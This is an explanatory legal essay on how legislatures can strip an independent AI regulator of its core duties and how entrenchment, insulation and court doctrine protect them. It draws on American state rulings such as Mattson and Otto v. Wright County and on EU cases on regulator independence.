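# Protecting the core duties of independent AI regulators from legislative change

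## What a regulator's core duties are and how they can be taken away

An independent regulator is a public body that applies rules to an industry and makes decisions without day-to-day direction from elected politicians. Competition authorities and nuclear safety commissions are examples. Legislatures create most of these bodies, set their duties by law, and can change that law later. A regulator can therefore continue to exist after the legislature has removed the duties that justified creating it or given them to another body. For example, a legislature that gives an artificial intelligence (AI) regulator the power to stop a dangerous system can transfer that power to a weaker body a few years later, or abolish it.

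Who holds a duty is a separate question from who controls the holder. A law that moves the testing of AI systems from a regulator to a ministry changes who holds the duty. A president who replaces the regulator's head with a loyalist leaves the regulator's legal duties unchanged but gains control over how it carries them out. Metzger (2011) makes the related point in *Designing Agency Independence* that the right way to build an independent agency depends on what it should be independent from.

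### Constitutional and statutory offices

A constitutional office is one that the constitution creates or names. Many American state constitutions, for instance, name an attorney general or an auditor. A statutory office is created by an ordinary law, and a later ordinary law can change or abolish it. American courts have long treated this as settled. Idaho's Supreme Court held in *Smylie v. Williams* (1959) that the legislature can modify, control or abolish an office it created. The Utah judges who decided *State Ex Rel. Hammond v. Maxfield* (1942) all agreed that a legislature may abolish what it has created, and found the case law elsewhere almost unanimous.

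The same is true under federal law in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes the Supreme Court's statement that Congress has "plenary control over the salary, duties, and even existence of executive offices." The briefing lists limits on that control, such as the rules that Congress may not carry out the laws itself or intrude on powers that belong to the President alone. These limits protect the presidency, but none of them gives an agency a claim to keep its own duties.

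Partly for this reason, some countries put their watchdogs in the constitution, a growing trend according to International IDEA's *Independent institutions enhancing democratic integrity and accountability*. This protection is incomplete, because a constitution may name an office but leave its duties to ordinary law. In *Torres v. Grant* (1957), the New Mexico court said that a legislature may not strip such an office of everything and leave "an empty shell", but that limit does not settle how much the legislature may take.

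### Core functions, and an imaginary commission

A core function is a duty so central to an office that, without it, the office would be one in name only. An invented example shows what that means in practice. Suppose a national legislature passes an ordinary statute creating an AI Safety Commission with four duties:

- testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) before their developers release them
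- investigating incidents
- setting safety standards
- ordering a halt when a model proves too dangerous to train further or to release.

The Commission has a head, whom the president appoints, a yearly budget, and a staff of engineers, investigators and lawyers.

These powers are fairly standard for a serious regulator. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading countries' AI policies, reserves its top description for an oversight body with guaranteed independence and powers to make rules, investigate and enforce. The Commission makes rules by setting standards, investigates through its testing and incident work, and can enforce through the halt order.

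The word "core" is useful, but it doesn't settle which of the four duties qualify. If the legislature gives standard-setting to someone else, the Commission can still test models, investigate accidents and stop a release. It is weaker, but recognisably the same body. If the legislature instead takes away testing and the halt order, the Commission can only investigate accidents and publish standards that it has no means of enforcing. Many people would say that it has become a different office. Others would draw the line earlier, and a legislature that removes one duty every few years may never cross anyone's line in a single step.

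### Entrenchment, insulation and durability

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, explain it with a law that bans bicycles in a park. An entrenching version adds that repealing the ban requires a two-thirds majority. But a later majority of 51 per cent could repeal the two-thirds rule first and then the ban. A self-entrenching clause prevents that by applying the two-thirds requirement to itself as well as to the ban. The traditional American view is that an ordinary statute cannot lawfully do this.

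A later legislature could get around even a perfect clause. Posner and Vermeule imagine one that leaves the bicycle ban unchanged but orders the park police to concentrate on littering and ignore cyclists, so people cycle despite the ban. They are not much troubled by this, since courts already have to spot disguised conflicts between laws in tax and constitutional cases. It matters more for a regulator, because so much of its work depends on staff, money and instructions that the founding statute may hardly mention.

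Insulation is the set of features that keep elected politicians from directing a regulator day to day. These include separate funding, fixed terms, and for-cause removal protection, which means the head can be removed only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* (2026) notes that a fixed term alone may discourage a president from removing someone but does not prevent it, and that combining a term with a for-cause rule has protected officials more. It lists 33 federal boards and commissions with at least one full-time member whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. The founding laws of 16 of them had for-cause rules, with terms of three to fourteen years.

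Insulating a regulator from political pressure does not by itself stop the legislature from changing the regulator's duties. If the legislature moves those duties elsewhere, a commissioner with a seven-year term and full protection from dismissal can serve the whole term with nothing to do. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs 2015) describes how politicians hand decisions to an insulated agency or central bank so that their policies will outlast them. This works only if later politicians cannot easily take the decisions back, a condition the paper calls "crucial, yet often overlooked".

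Durability is how long an agency or its duties last in practice, regardless of their legal protection. Something can be durable without being entrenched. Levinson and Sachs point out that laws against murder last because voters continue to want them, not because they are entrenched. Vermeule's review of *A Republic of Statutes* makes the same distinction with the Voting Rights Act and the Administrative Procedure Act (the general law on how federal agencies make decisions). Both are central to American government, but Congress could repeal either by the same procedure and majorities that enacted it. A regulator's survival for forty years therefore does not show that the law protected it.

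### Six ways to lose the work

The table lists the main ways a regulator can lose its core duties, using the imaginary Commission as the example. For preemption, where a higher level of government displaces the laws of a lower one, the example is a copy of the Commission set up by a single state.

| Route | Who acts | Invented illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition | Legislature | A new majority repeals the Commission's founding statute, and the office closes at the end of the financial year. |
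| Reassignment | Legislature, or the executive where a statute allows it | A new law moves model testing to the trade ministry, which also has the job of attracting AI investment. |
| Making the role optional | Legislature | An amendment changes "developers must submit each model for testing" to "developers may submit", and most of them stop. |
| Cutting money or staff | Legislature through the budget; executive through hiring and spending decisions | The budget pays for three of the Commission's forty investigators. |
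| Replacing the head | Executive | The president dismisses the head a week after she orders a halt and appoints a critic of halt orders. |
| Preemption | Higher level of government | Congress forbids states to require safety tests of AI models, and the state commission's testers have nothing left to test. |

Abolition is the most direct of these, and the law does little to prevent it for a statutory office. In *Robinson v. White* (1870), the Arkansas Supreme Court treated the legislature's control over such offices as absolute. In *AGO 75-149* (1975), the Florida Attorney General advised that a legislature may abolish an office at any time, even while an elected incumbent occupies it.

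Reassignment, a law that moves a duty from one office to another body, public or private, probably attracts less attention because nothing visibly closes. In the United States this too is mainly a decision for Congress, which has primary constitutional responsibility for how the executive branch is organised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Reorganization*. The Congressional Research Service also cites a Justice Department opinion that the President may not move a bureau's statutory duties from one Cabinet department to another without an act of Congress. Congress once gave presidents a much wider power to reorganise, which Richard Nixon used to create the Environmental Protection Agency, but that power has expired. Duties are easier to move within a department. The Secretary of Homeland Security used a general power to organise the department to move the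 Federal Air Marshal Service from one agency to another in 2003 and back in 2005. A safety commission inside a large ministry is therefore more exposed than one that stands alone, since the minister may be able to rearrange it without asking the legislature.

The duties of a body with no founding statute are even easier to change. The United Kingdom's AI institute has no legislative basis, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that a political decision changed its scope.

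A legislature can make a regulator's role optional by changing a single word. The Commission would keep its testers, its laboratory and its legal authority to test, but developers would no longer have to take part. No other body would gain the duty, so a court looking for a transfer of power would not find one.

Cutting a regulator's funding can stop it from carrying out its duties without changing the law that sets them. American agencies may spend only what Congress appropriates, so if Congress does not want to be seen repealing a safety law, it can withhold the money to enforce it. The executive has less freedom to cut off funding than it sometimes claims. In 1973 Nixon left the Office of Economic Opportunity, an agency that ran grant programmes, out of his budget request for the following year, and its head told grant recipients to start winding down. A federal court stopped the shutdown.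 According to the Congressional Research Service, the judge held that an official whose job is to carry out a programme has no power to end it while Congress requires it to continue. The ruling would not have protected the agency from Congress itself, since the judge stressed that there was no legislation to the contrary.

Replacing a regulator's head leaves its duties in place but changes who controls them. The Commission still has the legal power to order a halt but never uses it. For-cause protection is the usual defence, but the Congressional Research Service observes that a protected appointee may still follow the President's wishes for political or policy reasons. When the Service wrote in March 2026, the Supreme Court was still considering, in the *Slaughter* case, whether such protection was constitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court ruled that June, and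 the value of a for-cause clause in American federal law now depends on that ruling.

The effect of preemption depends largely on whether the higher law sets a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling bars lower governments from setting stricter rules, while a floor sets a minimum and lets stricter rules stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would have set a ceiling by barring states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors published an outline of a rewrite that would set a floor instead, so more protective state laws would survive. A state commission that could lose most of its work under the July bill could keep it under the November outline.

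### Why protect these duties, and why not

The case for protecting a regulator's duties starts with the benefit to a government of making promises that its successors cannot easily break. Posner and Vermeule give the example of a lender who may accept a lower interest rate if a future government cannot repudiate the debt without a supermajority. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to spend heavily on safety engineering will consider whether the Commission will still be able to halt a release in five years. If the next majority can quickly repeal that power, waiting may be cheaper than complying.

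Regulated firms also have a reason to keep pressing legislators after public attention fades. Federal requirements could cut the industry's profits if they slow the release of new models or force changes to products, as Reuters noted in *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). That group, Leading the Future, says it wants a strong national framework for AI, but it opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI developers, executives and investors to industry-affiliated political groups at more than $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. That is an advocacy group's count, and the total does not represent a single side, since Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money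 into state elections*, found political spending groups active on both sides of the regulation debate. Direct lobbying is also growing. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports a spike in the third quarter of the year. Concern about such one-sided pressure is an old reason for insulating agencies and is the subject of Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (2010).

The argument against entrenchment is that voters must be able to correct mistakes. Levinson and Sachs record the standard complaint that entrenchment lets the "dead hand" of the past overrule present majorities and locks in outdated decisions. Sterk (2003), replying to Posner and Vermeule, adds that special interests can abuse entrenchment too. This weakens the lobbying argument for entrenchment, because an industry with enough influence to gut a strong regulator might also have enough to entrench a weak one.

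Outdated rules are a greater concern in AI than in most fields. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that may not remain a useful indicator of danger as training methods change. If the Commission's founding statute had used the same threshold and required a two-thirds vote to alter it, a minority of legislators could keep the Commission testing the wrong models for years.

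## American state court rulings on stripping constitutional offices

Article V of Minnesota's constitution lists the executive officers whom voters elect and leaves their duties to be "prescribed by law". Several other state constitutions use the same phrase. Read literally, it lets the legislature remove all of a treasurer's duties, which would in practice close an office that the constitution requires. State judges have dealt with this conflict since at least 1874, and most have found an unwritten limit that allows the legislature to change an officer's duties but not to remove the core ones.

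### How the rule developed

California's *Love v. Baehr* (1874) is the oldest of the rulings that Scott (1986) gathered in *State ex rel. Mattson v. Kiedrowski*, when Minnesota's Supreme Court faced the question. The California judges admitted that their constitution put no express limit on the legislature, but they found an implied one in the definition of the office. They reasoned that almost every state had long had a secretary of state, a controller, a treasurer and an attorney general, so the drafters of California's constitution knew what those officers did and must have had the same kind of work in mind.

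North Dakota's court applied the idea to a much smaller loss of duties. The state had banned alcohol, and a 1907 law let the governor appoint an "enforcement commissioner" for places where local officials were failing to enforce the ban. The commissioner had the powers of the elected state's attorneys, who were the county prosecutors, and could appoint special sheriffs. A judge barred one of the commissioner's deputies from a grand jury room, the deputy went in anyway, and the resulting contempt case depended on whether the deputy's office was lawful. Fisk (1907), in *Ex parte Corliss*, held that it was not. He accepted that the legislature could change the duties of sheriffs and prosecutors, but not that it could strip them, "even temporarily, of a portion of their inherent functions" and give that portion to central appointees. He reasoned that if the legislature could take a portion, it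 could take everything, and could equally appoint a special enforcement governor or a special enforcement court.

In his dissent in *Ex parte Corliss*, Spalding described counties whose voters had knowingly elected prosecutors and sheriffs opposed to the alcohol ban, some of whom had promised not to enforce it. He argued that the majority had given each county a veto over state criminal law, and compared this to South Carolina's claim in 1832 that it could nullify acts of Congress. He also pointed out that the 1907 law relieved no local officer of any duty, and that the state constitution required the legislature to provide for enforcement of the ban.

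Spalding had identified a real drawback of the rule. A legislature may want to move a duty because the officer who holds it refuses to perform it, and Fisk's rule blocks that transfer as well as hostile ones. Fisk answered that the people could amend the constitution or use the existing procedures for removing officials who neglect their work.

The Illinois court stated the rule more briefly in *American Legion Post No. 279 v. Barrett* (1939). The Illinois constitution required the treasurer only to perform whatever duties the law required. But the court said that his duties followed from the nature of the office and that the legislature could not take them away.

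Arizona's leading case, *Hudson v. Kelly*, arose when the state treasurer refused to pay a company for tyres it had sold to the state highway department. The elected state auditor had approved the payment, but the treasurer refused because a new law required all purchases to go through a new department of finance. The court ordered the payment and struck down the whole law, and La Prade (1953) then explained its reasons.

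Scott's later summary describes the case as a transfer of duties from the auditor to an appointed controller, but the law was less direct. Until the constitution could be amended, it made the elected auditor the controller and formally gave her all her old powers. It also put her under a commissioner of finance whom the governor appointed and could dismiss at will. She needed the commissioner's approval to hire assistants and to make rules for her own division. She therefore kept her duties, but the commissioner gained control over how she performed them. La Prade treated this as equivalent to abolishing the office, because an auditor had to be independent of the bodies whose accounts she checked, and under the new law the finance board would have been auditing its own purchases.

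To define "auditor", La Prade quoted an old New York case that traced the word to a king's officer who checked other officials' accounts. He also had to address a contrary precedent from 1939. In a dispute over who should control a single piece of litigation, the same court had said that the legislature could add to or subtract from the attorney general's duties almost without limit. It had dismissed the idea of a legislature taking all of an officer's duties as too unlikely to need a rule. La Prade replied that this had now happened, and that the earlier court had been wrong to find so few limits.

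New Mexico's legislature reached the same result in two steps. In 1957 it took away the state auditor's job of checking payments before they went out and gave him the job of auditing accounts afterwards, which another official had done since 1915. The state's Supreme Court allowed this exchange in *Torres v. Grant*, the ruling in which it warned against leaving "an empty shell". In 1965 the legislature moved the auditing of accounts to a commission of its own, ordered the auditor to hand over his equipment and records, and set his salary at one dollar a year from 1967.

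Carmody (1968), writing for a unanimous court in *Thompson v. Legislative Audit Comm'n*, struck down the 1965 law because it left the auditor with almost no auditing duties, even though he still sat on two state boards and remained in the line of succession to the governor. Later budgets had given the auditor several thousand dollars a year, but Carmody wrote that paying a salary for a job without duties did not preserve the job. Voters had also recently rejected a constitutional amendment to abolish the elected auditor, and Carmody would not let the legislature do by statute what they had refused to do by amendment.

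Carmody judged the two laws by their combined effect. Arizona had done in one statute what New Mexico had done in two, and he saw no other difference between the cases. When a legislature removes an office's functions gradually, the office's protection depends on judges being willing to consider the laws together, because a court that looked only at the latest law might see the loss of a single function.

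### The Minnesota treasurer

*Mattson* arose after Minnesota's legislature moved most of the work of the elected state treasurer, Robert Mattson, to the commissioner of finance in June 1985. The commissioner's post existed only by statute.

The change transferred several duties from the treasurer's office to the commissioner. Until then, state agencies sent much of the money they received to the treasurer's office in batches, and his staff recounted the cash, issued receipts, and made large cheques available for immediate investment. They reconciled the state's bank statements, opened its bank accounts and approved the collateral that banks pledged. They also checked the state's payment orders against the finance department's records before honouring them, calculated two or three times a day how much money was free to invest, and managed the payments of interest and principal on state bonds.

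Mattson kept a seat on the State Board of Investment and the duty to maintain a separate record of the state bond fund, both of which the constitution specifically gave him. The legislature also left him a seat on another state council and a daily cash report from the commissioner. Scott observed that even the bond record might be hard to maintain, since most of the financial information had moved to the other department.

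The office had 20 positions before the change, three of them vacant. Nine moved to the finance department, the legislature abolished seven and a half, and three and a half remained. Its yearly appropriation fell from $584,600 to $162,600, a cut of about 72 per cent.

The state's attorney general and his chief deputy defended the law in *Respondent's Brief* (Humphrey and Harbison, 1986), which argued that "prescribed by law" was plain English and left judges nothing to interpret. The drafters of the constitution had written a few duties into it, such as the bond fund record, so they knew how to protect a duty when they wanted to. The brief also relied on a transitional clause from statehood, which kept the territorial laws in force until they expired or the legislature altered or repealed them. The treasurer's duties in 1858 closely resembled the ones that Mattson called inherent. Since the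 founders had expressly allowed the legislature to repeal those duties, the argument went, they could not be beyond its reach.

The history in the brief also worked against Mattson. The legislature had changed the treasurer's functions at least 30 times since 1858. In 1860 the treasurer directly received about $113,000 in property taxes, out of a total state income of $139,000, but by 1985 he collected none of the major taxes. Other officials had always approved the state's payments. For years a machine in the finance department had even stamped the treasurer's signature on payment orders.

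The court nonetheless ruled for Mattson in August 1986. Scott agreed that the legislature could change the treasurer's duties, and listed examples from 1858 on. In his view, the earlier laws had only modified some of the office's functions, while the 1985 law removed all of its independent power over receiving, keeping and paying out state money. Those functions made a treasurer different from the other officers named in the constitution. Nearly every state had a treasurer in 1857, when Minnesota drafted its constitution, so the drafters must have known what the title meant. The title therefore limited what the legislature could do under the "prescribed by law" clause.

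Scott's second argument was that the drafters had provided only one way to eliminate an executive office, which was to amend the constitution. They had deliberately divided executive power among six elected officers because they remembered the powerful royal governors of the colonial period. Removing all of an office's independent core functions by statute in effect abolished the office and took that decision away from the voters.

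This second argument is harder to answer than the first. The meaning of "treasurer" in 1857 is open to dispute, and Scott does not address the transitional clause in his opinion. But even someone who accepts the state's account of the history has to explain why the drafters would require a public vote to abolish an office if the legislature could strip it of its duties without one.

Scott also found no sign of a serious study of what a modern treasurer should do, and said that the conduct of the individual treasurer seemed to have prompted the law. If so, he wrote, legislators could have impeached him. Impeachment would have targeted the treasurer without damaging the office.

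The court ordered the finance department to return the functions and the nine positions. It also added the $373,300 appropriated for them to the treasurer's budget for the 1987 financial year, bringing it to $537,000, still somewhat below its old level. The court did not mention the abolished posts in its order.

The ruling preserved the office of treasurer for twelve years, until voters made the decision that Scott had said belonged to them. They approved an amendment abolishing the office at the general election of 3 November 1998, according to a footnote in *Otto v. Wright County* (Bjorkman, 2017).

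### The Minnesota auditor

Minnesota's next dispute of this kind was over a law that gave counties a choice of auditor rather than transferring the state auditor's duties. The state auditor, Rebecca Otto, had been deciding which of the state's 87 counties her office would audit and which had to hire private accountants. In the last cycle under that system, she took 59 and sent 28 to private firms. The law, passed in 2015, required a yearly audit of every county and let each county choose between the state auditor and a private firm. Otto notified 61 counties that her office would audit them for the next three years and sent them contracts, which 50 refused to sign.

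Otto sued three of those counties in 2016. She argued that auditing counties was a core function of her office and that the legislature had let the counties take it away. The work was important to her office, since about 64 per cent of her staff audited counties or supported those audits, and county fees supplied about 60 per cent of her budget.

Bjorkman, writing for the Court of Appeals, agreed that county audits were a core function. The evidence included early statutes and an 1858 letter in which Minnesota's first state auditor asked for county financial records. The counties objected that a different official, the public examiner, had done these audits from 1878 to 1973. Bjorkman replied that going unchallenged for a century did not make a transfer constitutional.

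That reply exposes a weakness in the historical method. *Former State Auditor Otto's Lawsuit Involving Counties' Use of Private Auditors* (James 2019), a memo by a lawyer for the Minnesota Senate, describes the state auditor before 1973 as the state's chief controller and bookkeeper. In 1973 the legislature moved the power to approve payments from the auditor to the new finance department and made the auditor responsible for county audits. An office can evidently have most of its original work replaced without a lawsuit. If judges then look to the 1850s for the office's core, they may protect a duty that the office did not perform for most of its history.

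Bjorkman found that county audits were a core function but still upheld the law. The law modified the function without transferring it, because Otto could still set accounting standards, visit a county without notice, demand information from its private accountants and carry out further examinations herself.

Cleary dissented in *Otto v. Wright County* because of the law's effect on the auditor's funding. In 2013 the legislature had set up a fund that sent county fees directly to the auditor, and her general funding then fell by more than 75 per cent. Two years later the legislature let counties stop paying those fees. Otto predicted that losing 50 counties would cost her about $3.9 million a year and at least 44 per cent of her budget. She also expected to have to dismiss experienced staff and charge the remaining counties more, which would drive more of them away. Cleary expected these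 losses to turn the office into an empty shell, and saw no real difference between demolishing a constitutional office and dismantling it.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in April 2018. In *Otto v. Wright County*, Gildea (2018) declined to decide whether county audits were a core function, since the law would stand either way. The auditor still audited cities, towns and school districts and oversaw accounting standards. She could also re-examine any county at the county's expense, and the 2015 law did not abolish any of her positions. Otto had also argued that the legislature could not move an executive power to counties and private firms outside the constitutional structure. Gildea thought the auditor's continuing role in every county audit was a sufficient answer.

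Gildea noted that the legislature's appropriations for the auditor had held steady or risen. By then the legislature had also closed the fee fund, directed future fees into the state's general account, and given the auditor $19.785 million for the two years 2018–19. Losing counties therefore no longer directly reduced the auditor's income, as Cleary's forecast had assumed it would, but the auditor now depended on the legislature's next budget.

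A 2017 law had also required the auditor to accept any private audit that met recognised industry standards. Otto saw the two laws together as an attempt to eliminate her office. Gildea expressed no opinion on the 2017 changes, though she repeated that the court would not let the legislature gut a constitutional office. Minnesota's court has therefore not yet decided whether it would consider successive losses of duties together, as New Mexico's did.

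### The resulting test

Taken together, the rulings suggest that a court will work through roughly these steps:

1. **Is the office in the constitution?** The doctrine does not protect statutory offices.
2. **What is the core?** Judges ask what the title meant when the constitution was adopted. They rely on early statutes, practice in other states and sometimes a dictionary.
3. **How much has the office lost?** In Minnesota the legislature crosses the line when it removes all of the office's independent core functions. Fisk's rule in North Dakota is stricter, since it forbids the transfer of even a portion.
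4. **Can the office still do the work itself?** Scott allowed a constitutional officer to share core functions with officials whose posts the legislature had created. Gildea upheld a law under which private firms could do most of the work, because the auditor could step in.
5. **What remains?** Judges look at the other duties and, less consistently, at staff and money. Bjorkman gave the budget little weight because *Mattson* had mentioned the cut only in a footnote. Gildea treated it as a relevant difference between the two cases.

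The third step decides most cases, and in Minnesota it favours the legislature. *Mattson* is a precedent only against taking everything from an office, so a well-advised legislature will leave the office something substantial. After *Otto*, the legislature can also let the people whom an office supervises choose someone else to supervise them.

### States that give the legislature more freedom

Scott called the core-function rule the majority position, so some courts disagreed. Humphrey and Harbison relied heavily on *People v. McCullough*, a 1912 Illinois case in which employees of the secretary of state challenged a new civil service commission. They quote the Illinois court as saying that a clause like Minnesota's left "the entire question of the powers and duties" of executive officers to the legislature, apart from anything the constitution specified. They also cited rulings from Kentucky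 and New Mexico to argue that a transitional clause like Minnesota's lets the legislature take away statutory duties. On the meaning of "prescribed by law", they cited rulings from Florida and Michigan and a 1919 case from North Dakota, Fisk's own state.

This was an advocate's list, and some of the cases may have established only that "law" means a statute. Several of the courts also moved away from their broad language when a legislature went further. New Mexico's court allowed the partial transfer of duties in 1957 but struck down the transfer of the rest in 1968. Arizona's court made its sweeping statement in 1939, when a single lawsuit was at stake, and corrected it in 1953. Illinois's court said in *Barrett*, 27 years after *McCullough*, that the treasurer could not lose the duties implied by his office. The two lines of cases are therefore closer than their wording suggests, because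 judges tend to describe the legislature as completely free when an officer has lost a few duties and to point to its limits when nearly all of them are gone.

In a different kind of dispute, North Carolina's legislature added a duty to a constitutional office. In December 2024 it overrode the governor's veto of a law that gave the elected state auditor the governor's power to appoint the State Board of Elections. The governor argued that the law interfered with his constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Legislative leaders replied that the constitution let them prescribe the auditor's duties. A panel of trial judges ruled for the governor in April 2025, but the state's Court of Appeals let the law take effect during the appeal, and the auditor appointed a new board in May.

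The Minnesota test gives the governor little help, because losing one set of appointments comes nowhere near leaving his office an empty shell. A Nevada ruling that La Prade quoted in *Hudson* helps the governor more. It held that a legislature may neither remove the duties that naturally belong to a constitutional office nor add duties foreign to it. Whether running elections is foreign to an auditor's office again depends on what the title "auditor" means.

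### An office without a history

These rulings protect only constitutional offices, so they would not cover an AI regulator created by an ordinary statute. Naming the regulator in the constitution would solve that problem, but judges would still have to identify its core duties. They could do this for treasurers because the office had existed for generations and nearly every state had one. The imaginary AI Safety Commission has no such history. A judge who asked what voters understood an "AI safety commission" to do when they approved it might find that some supporters expected a testing laboratory, others an accident investigator, and others an office that published guidance.

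The first law setting out the Commission's duties would probably become important evidence. Scott used an 1858 statute to show what Minnesota's early legislators thought a treasurer did, and Bjorkman relied on similar material for the auditor. The legislators who wrote that first law could therefore strongly influence what later judges treated as the core. If they were lukewarm about the Commission, they could list only a few minor duties and leave judges little to protect.

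Some of the reasoning depends less on history. The courts in La Prade and Carmody considered the purpose of an auditor and concluded that the job required independence from the officials who spent the money. The same argument could help the Commission if the legislature put it under a trade ministry responsible for attracting AI companies. The Commission might keep its staff and powers, as the Arizona auditor did on paper, but it would answer to people with an interest in the outcome of its tests.

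The election of officers is a more serious difference. Fisk said that the people had reserved certain work for officials they chose themselves, and Scott also described the rule as one against moving core functions from constitutional officers to appointees. If the Commission's members were appointed, moving their duties to another appointed body would not take away any choice voters had before, so the argument about elected officers would not apply. The argument from the amendment procedure would still apply, because a constitution that named the Commission would have to be amended to abolish it.

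Even a court that accepted model testing as one of the Commission's core duties might allow the legislature to weaken that duty. Suppose a new law let each developer choose between the Commission and a private testing firm, and most developers chose the firm. If the Commission could still demand the firm's results and repeat its tests, *Otto* suggests that the law would stand in Minnesota. It would stand even if the Commission could no longer afford engineers to repeat the tests, unless the court gave the budget more weight than Bjorkman did.

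A duty written into the constitution is much safer than one that judges must infer from an office's title. In *Torres*, the New Mexico court also said the legislature could not deprive an office of "a single prescribed constitutional duty". The auditor lost in 1957 because the state constitution prescribed no duties for his office.

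## Rulings outside the United States on reassigning an independent body's duties

Unlike the American state courts, courts elsewhere have sometimes protected regulators created by ordinary statute, because the state was required to have them under a higher law that the national parliament could not override. In the European Union (EU), that higher law is EU legislation. In South Africa, it was the constitution, which never mentions the kind of body at issue. Poland's leading case is closer to the American ones because it concerned a council named in the constitution, but the Polish judges used a test that favoured the council more than Minnesota's test would have.

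### How EU law binds a national parliament

Many EU laws are directives, which set results that every member state must achieve through its own laws. Several directives require each state to have an independent regulator in a particular field and list decisions that the regulator must make. If a state's law does not meet a directive's requirements, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can sue the state at the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A state that loses must comply without delay, according to a press note from the CJEU, and the Commission can go back to court for financial penalties if the state does not.

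In the CJEU's *Commission v Hungary* (2014), Hungary argued that obeying a judgment against it could conflict with its new constitution. The judges replied that a state cannot use its domestic law, even constitutional law, to excuse a breach of EU law.

This works like entrenchment of the regulator by a higher law. A national majority can still amend the regulator's founding statute by an ordinary vote, but only EU institutions can change the directive. The protection is limited in practice because the CJEU declares in these cases that the state has broken its obligations, but leaves the state to choose the remedy and does not rewrite the national law itself.

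Regulators can sometimes bring challenges in national courts as well. Belgium's federal energy regulator went to the country's Constitutional Court in 2013, arguing that the legislature had not let it exercise, with full independence, all the powers that EU law reserved for it. The court annulled some of the provisions the regulator had challenged.

### Decisions that EU law reserves for the regulator

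Germany's parliament once tried to decide in advance which telecommunications markets its regulator would regulate. Paragraph 9a of the telecommunications act defined "new markets" and, as a general rule, left them unregulated, with restrictive conditions for exceptions. The European Commission thought this would in effect shield Deutsche Telekom's fast internet network from competition, as the company had requested, even though it dominated the German broadband market. The In-House Lawyer's *Commission victorious in ‘regulatory holiday’ action brought against Germany* describes the dispute.

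Under paragraph 9a, the legislature took the decision itself and left the regulator to apply it, so no other agency gained a duty. The Commission sued in September 2007, and in December 2009 the CJEU ruled that Germany had breached three telecommunications directives, as MLex's *Court of Justice* (2009) reports. Germany had argued that the EU rules already contained a principle of not regulating new markets. The judges rejected this and, according to vLex, upheld both of the Commission's main complaints, that Germany had limited the regulator's discretion and that it had bypassed the procedure for consulting the Commission.

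The later energy case concerned Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates what companies pay to use the electricity and gas networks. In Section 24 of the energy act, parliament had let the federal government determine by order the conditions for network access and how the agency was to set the charges. When the lawsuit was announced, DW's *EU refers Germany to court over energy laws* (2018) reported the Commission's complaint that the agency therefore lacked "full discretion" over the charges.

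Pitruzzella's *Opinion of Advocate General Pitruzzella* (2021) gave the Court non-binding advice before it ruled. Chambers' *ECJ lawyer sees EU infringement of German energy market rules* summarises his view that states may organise their regulators as they like and issue general policy guidelines, but that section 24 intruded on a power belonging exclusively to the agency. The Court also found against Germany in September 2021. According to White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator*, the judgment requires a regulator to be independent of the national legislature as well as the government.

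An American state court would probably have upheld section 24 even if Germany's constitution had named the agency. The agency still applied the charging rules and had plenty of other work, so it was far from an empty shell. The directives gave it stronger protection because they specified which decisions it had to make, so a court did not have to work out what an energy regulator is for or how much of its work it could lose.

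The judgment came more than three years after the Commission announced the lawsuit and twelve years after the EU adopted the directives. On the day of the judgment, the Bundesnetzagentur (2021) announced that the ruling would force it to change how it worked, and Germany later amended its energy law.

A legislature has some room to act even when a duty is reserved for an independent regulator. In a 2025 case about Italian broadcasting frequencies, the legislature itself had decided that operators must pay for extra transmission capacity, set the conditions and defined who could take part. *CJEU Joined Cases C-764/23 to C-766/23 / Judgment* (2025), a summary by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reports the Court's ruling that a legislature may do this if it confines itself to principles and leaves the regulator "a substantial margin of discretion" over the technical details. It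 may not reduce the regulator to carrying out a procedure that the legislature has designed. This is again a question of degree, and lawyers can argue about whether a given rule is a principle or a detail.

Regulated companies may also have reasons to defend a regulator's decisions. An Italian ministry suspended the regulator's bidding procedure for television frequencies, and parliament then annulled it and replaced it with a very different one. One of the companies involved took Italy to the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU. In *Europa Way S.r.l. v. Italy* (2025), a case about freedom of expression, the judges treated the change as an interference with the company's ability to obtain frequencies. A company that expected to benefit from a regulator's procedure may therefore be able to challenge its removal, but it has no reason to sue when the change suits it.

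### Independence from ministers

Other EU cases concern who controls a regulator rather than which decisions it makes. A 1995 directive on personal data required each member state to have supervisory authorities that acted "with complete independence". Germany's regional governments oversaw the authorities that checked how private companies handled data, and could influence, cancel or replace their decisions. Germany argued that the authorities had to be independent of the companies they supervised, and that government oversight was only the administration checking itself.

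In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the CJEU rejected that reading because the directive called for "complete" independence. The court accepted that the regional governments wanted only to ensure that the authorities followed the law. But a government might be involved in processing data through a contract or partnership with a company, want access to private databases for taxation or policing, or favour companies that mattered to the regional economy.

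The risk of political influence was enough for the judges, who did not require proof that any minister had interfered. They reasoned that officials might adjust their decisions in advance to suit the government, which the judges called "prior compliance", and that the public needed to see the authorities as "above any suspicion of partiality". Both reasons would apply to an AI regulator under a trade ministry, even if the minister never gave an order.

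Germany was slow to change its system. In April 2011, thirteen months after the judgment, the Commission sent a formal letter asking Germany to comply (Dissent, 2011, *European Commission requests Germany to ensure independence of data supervisory authority*).

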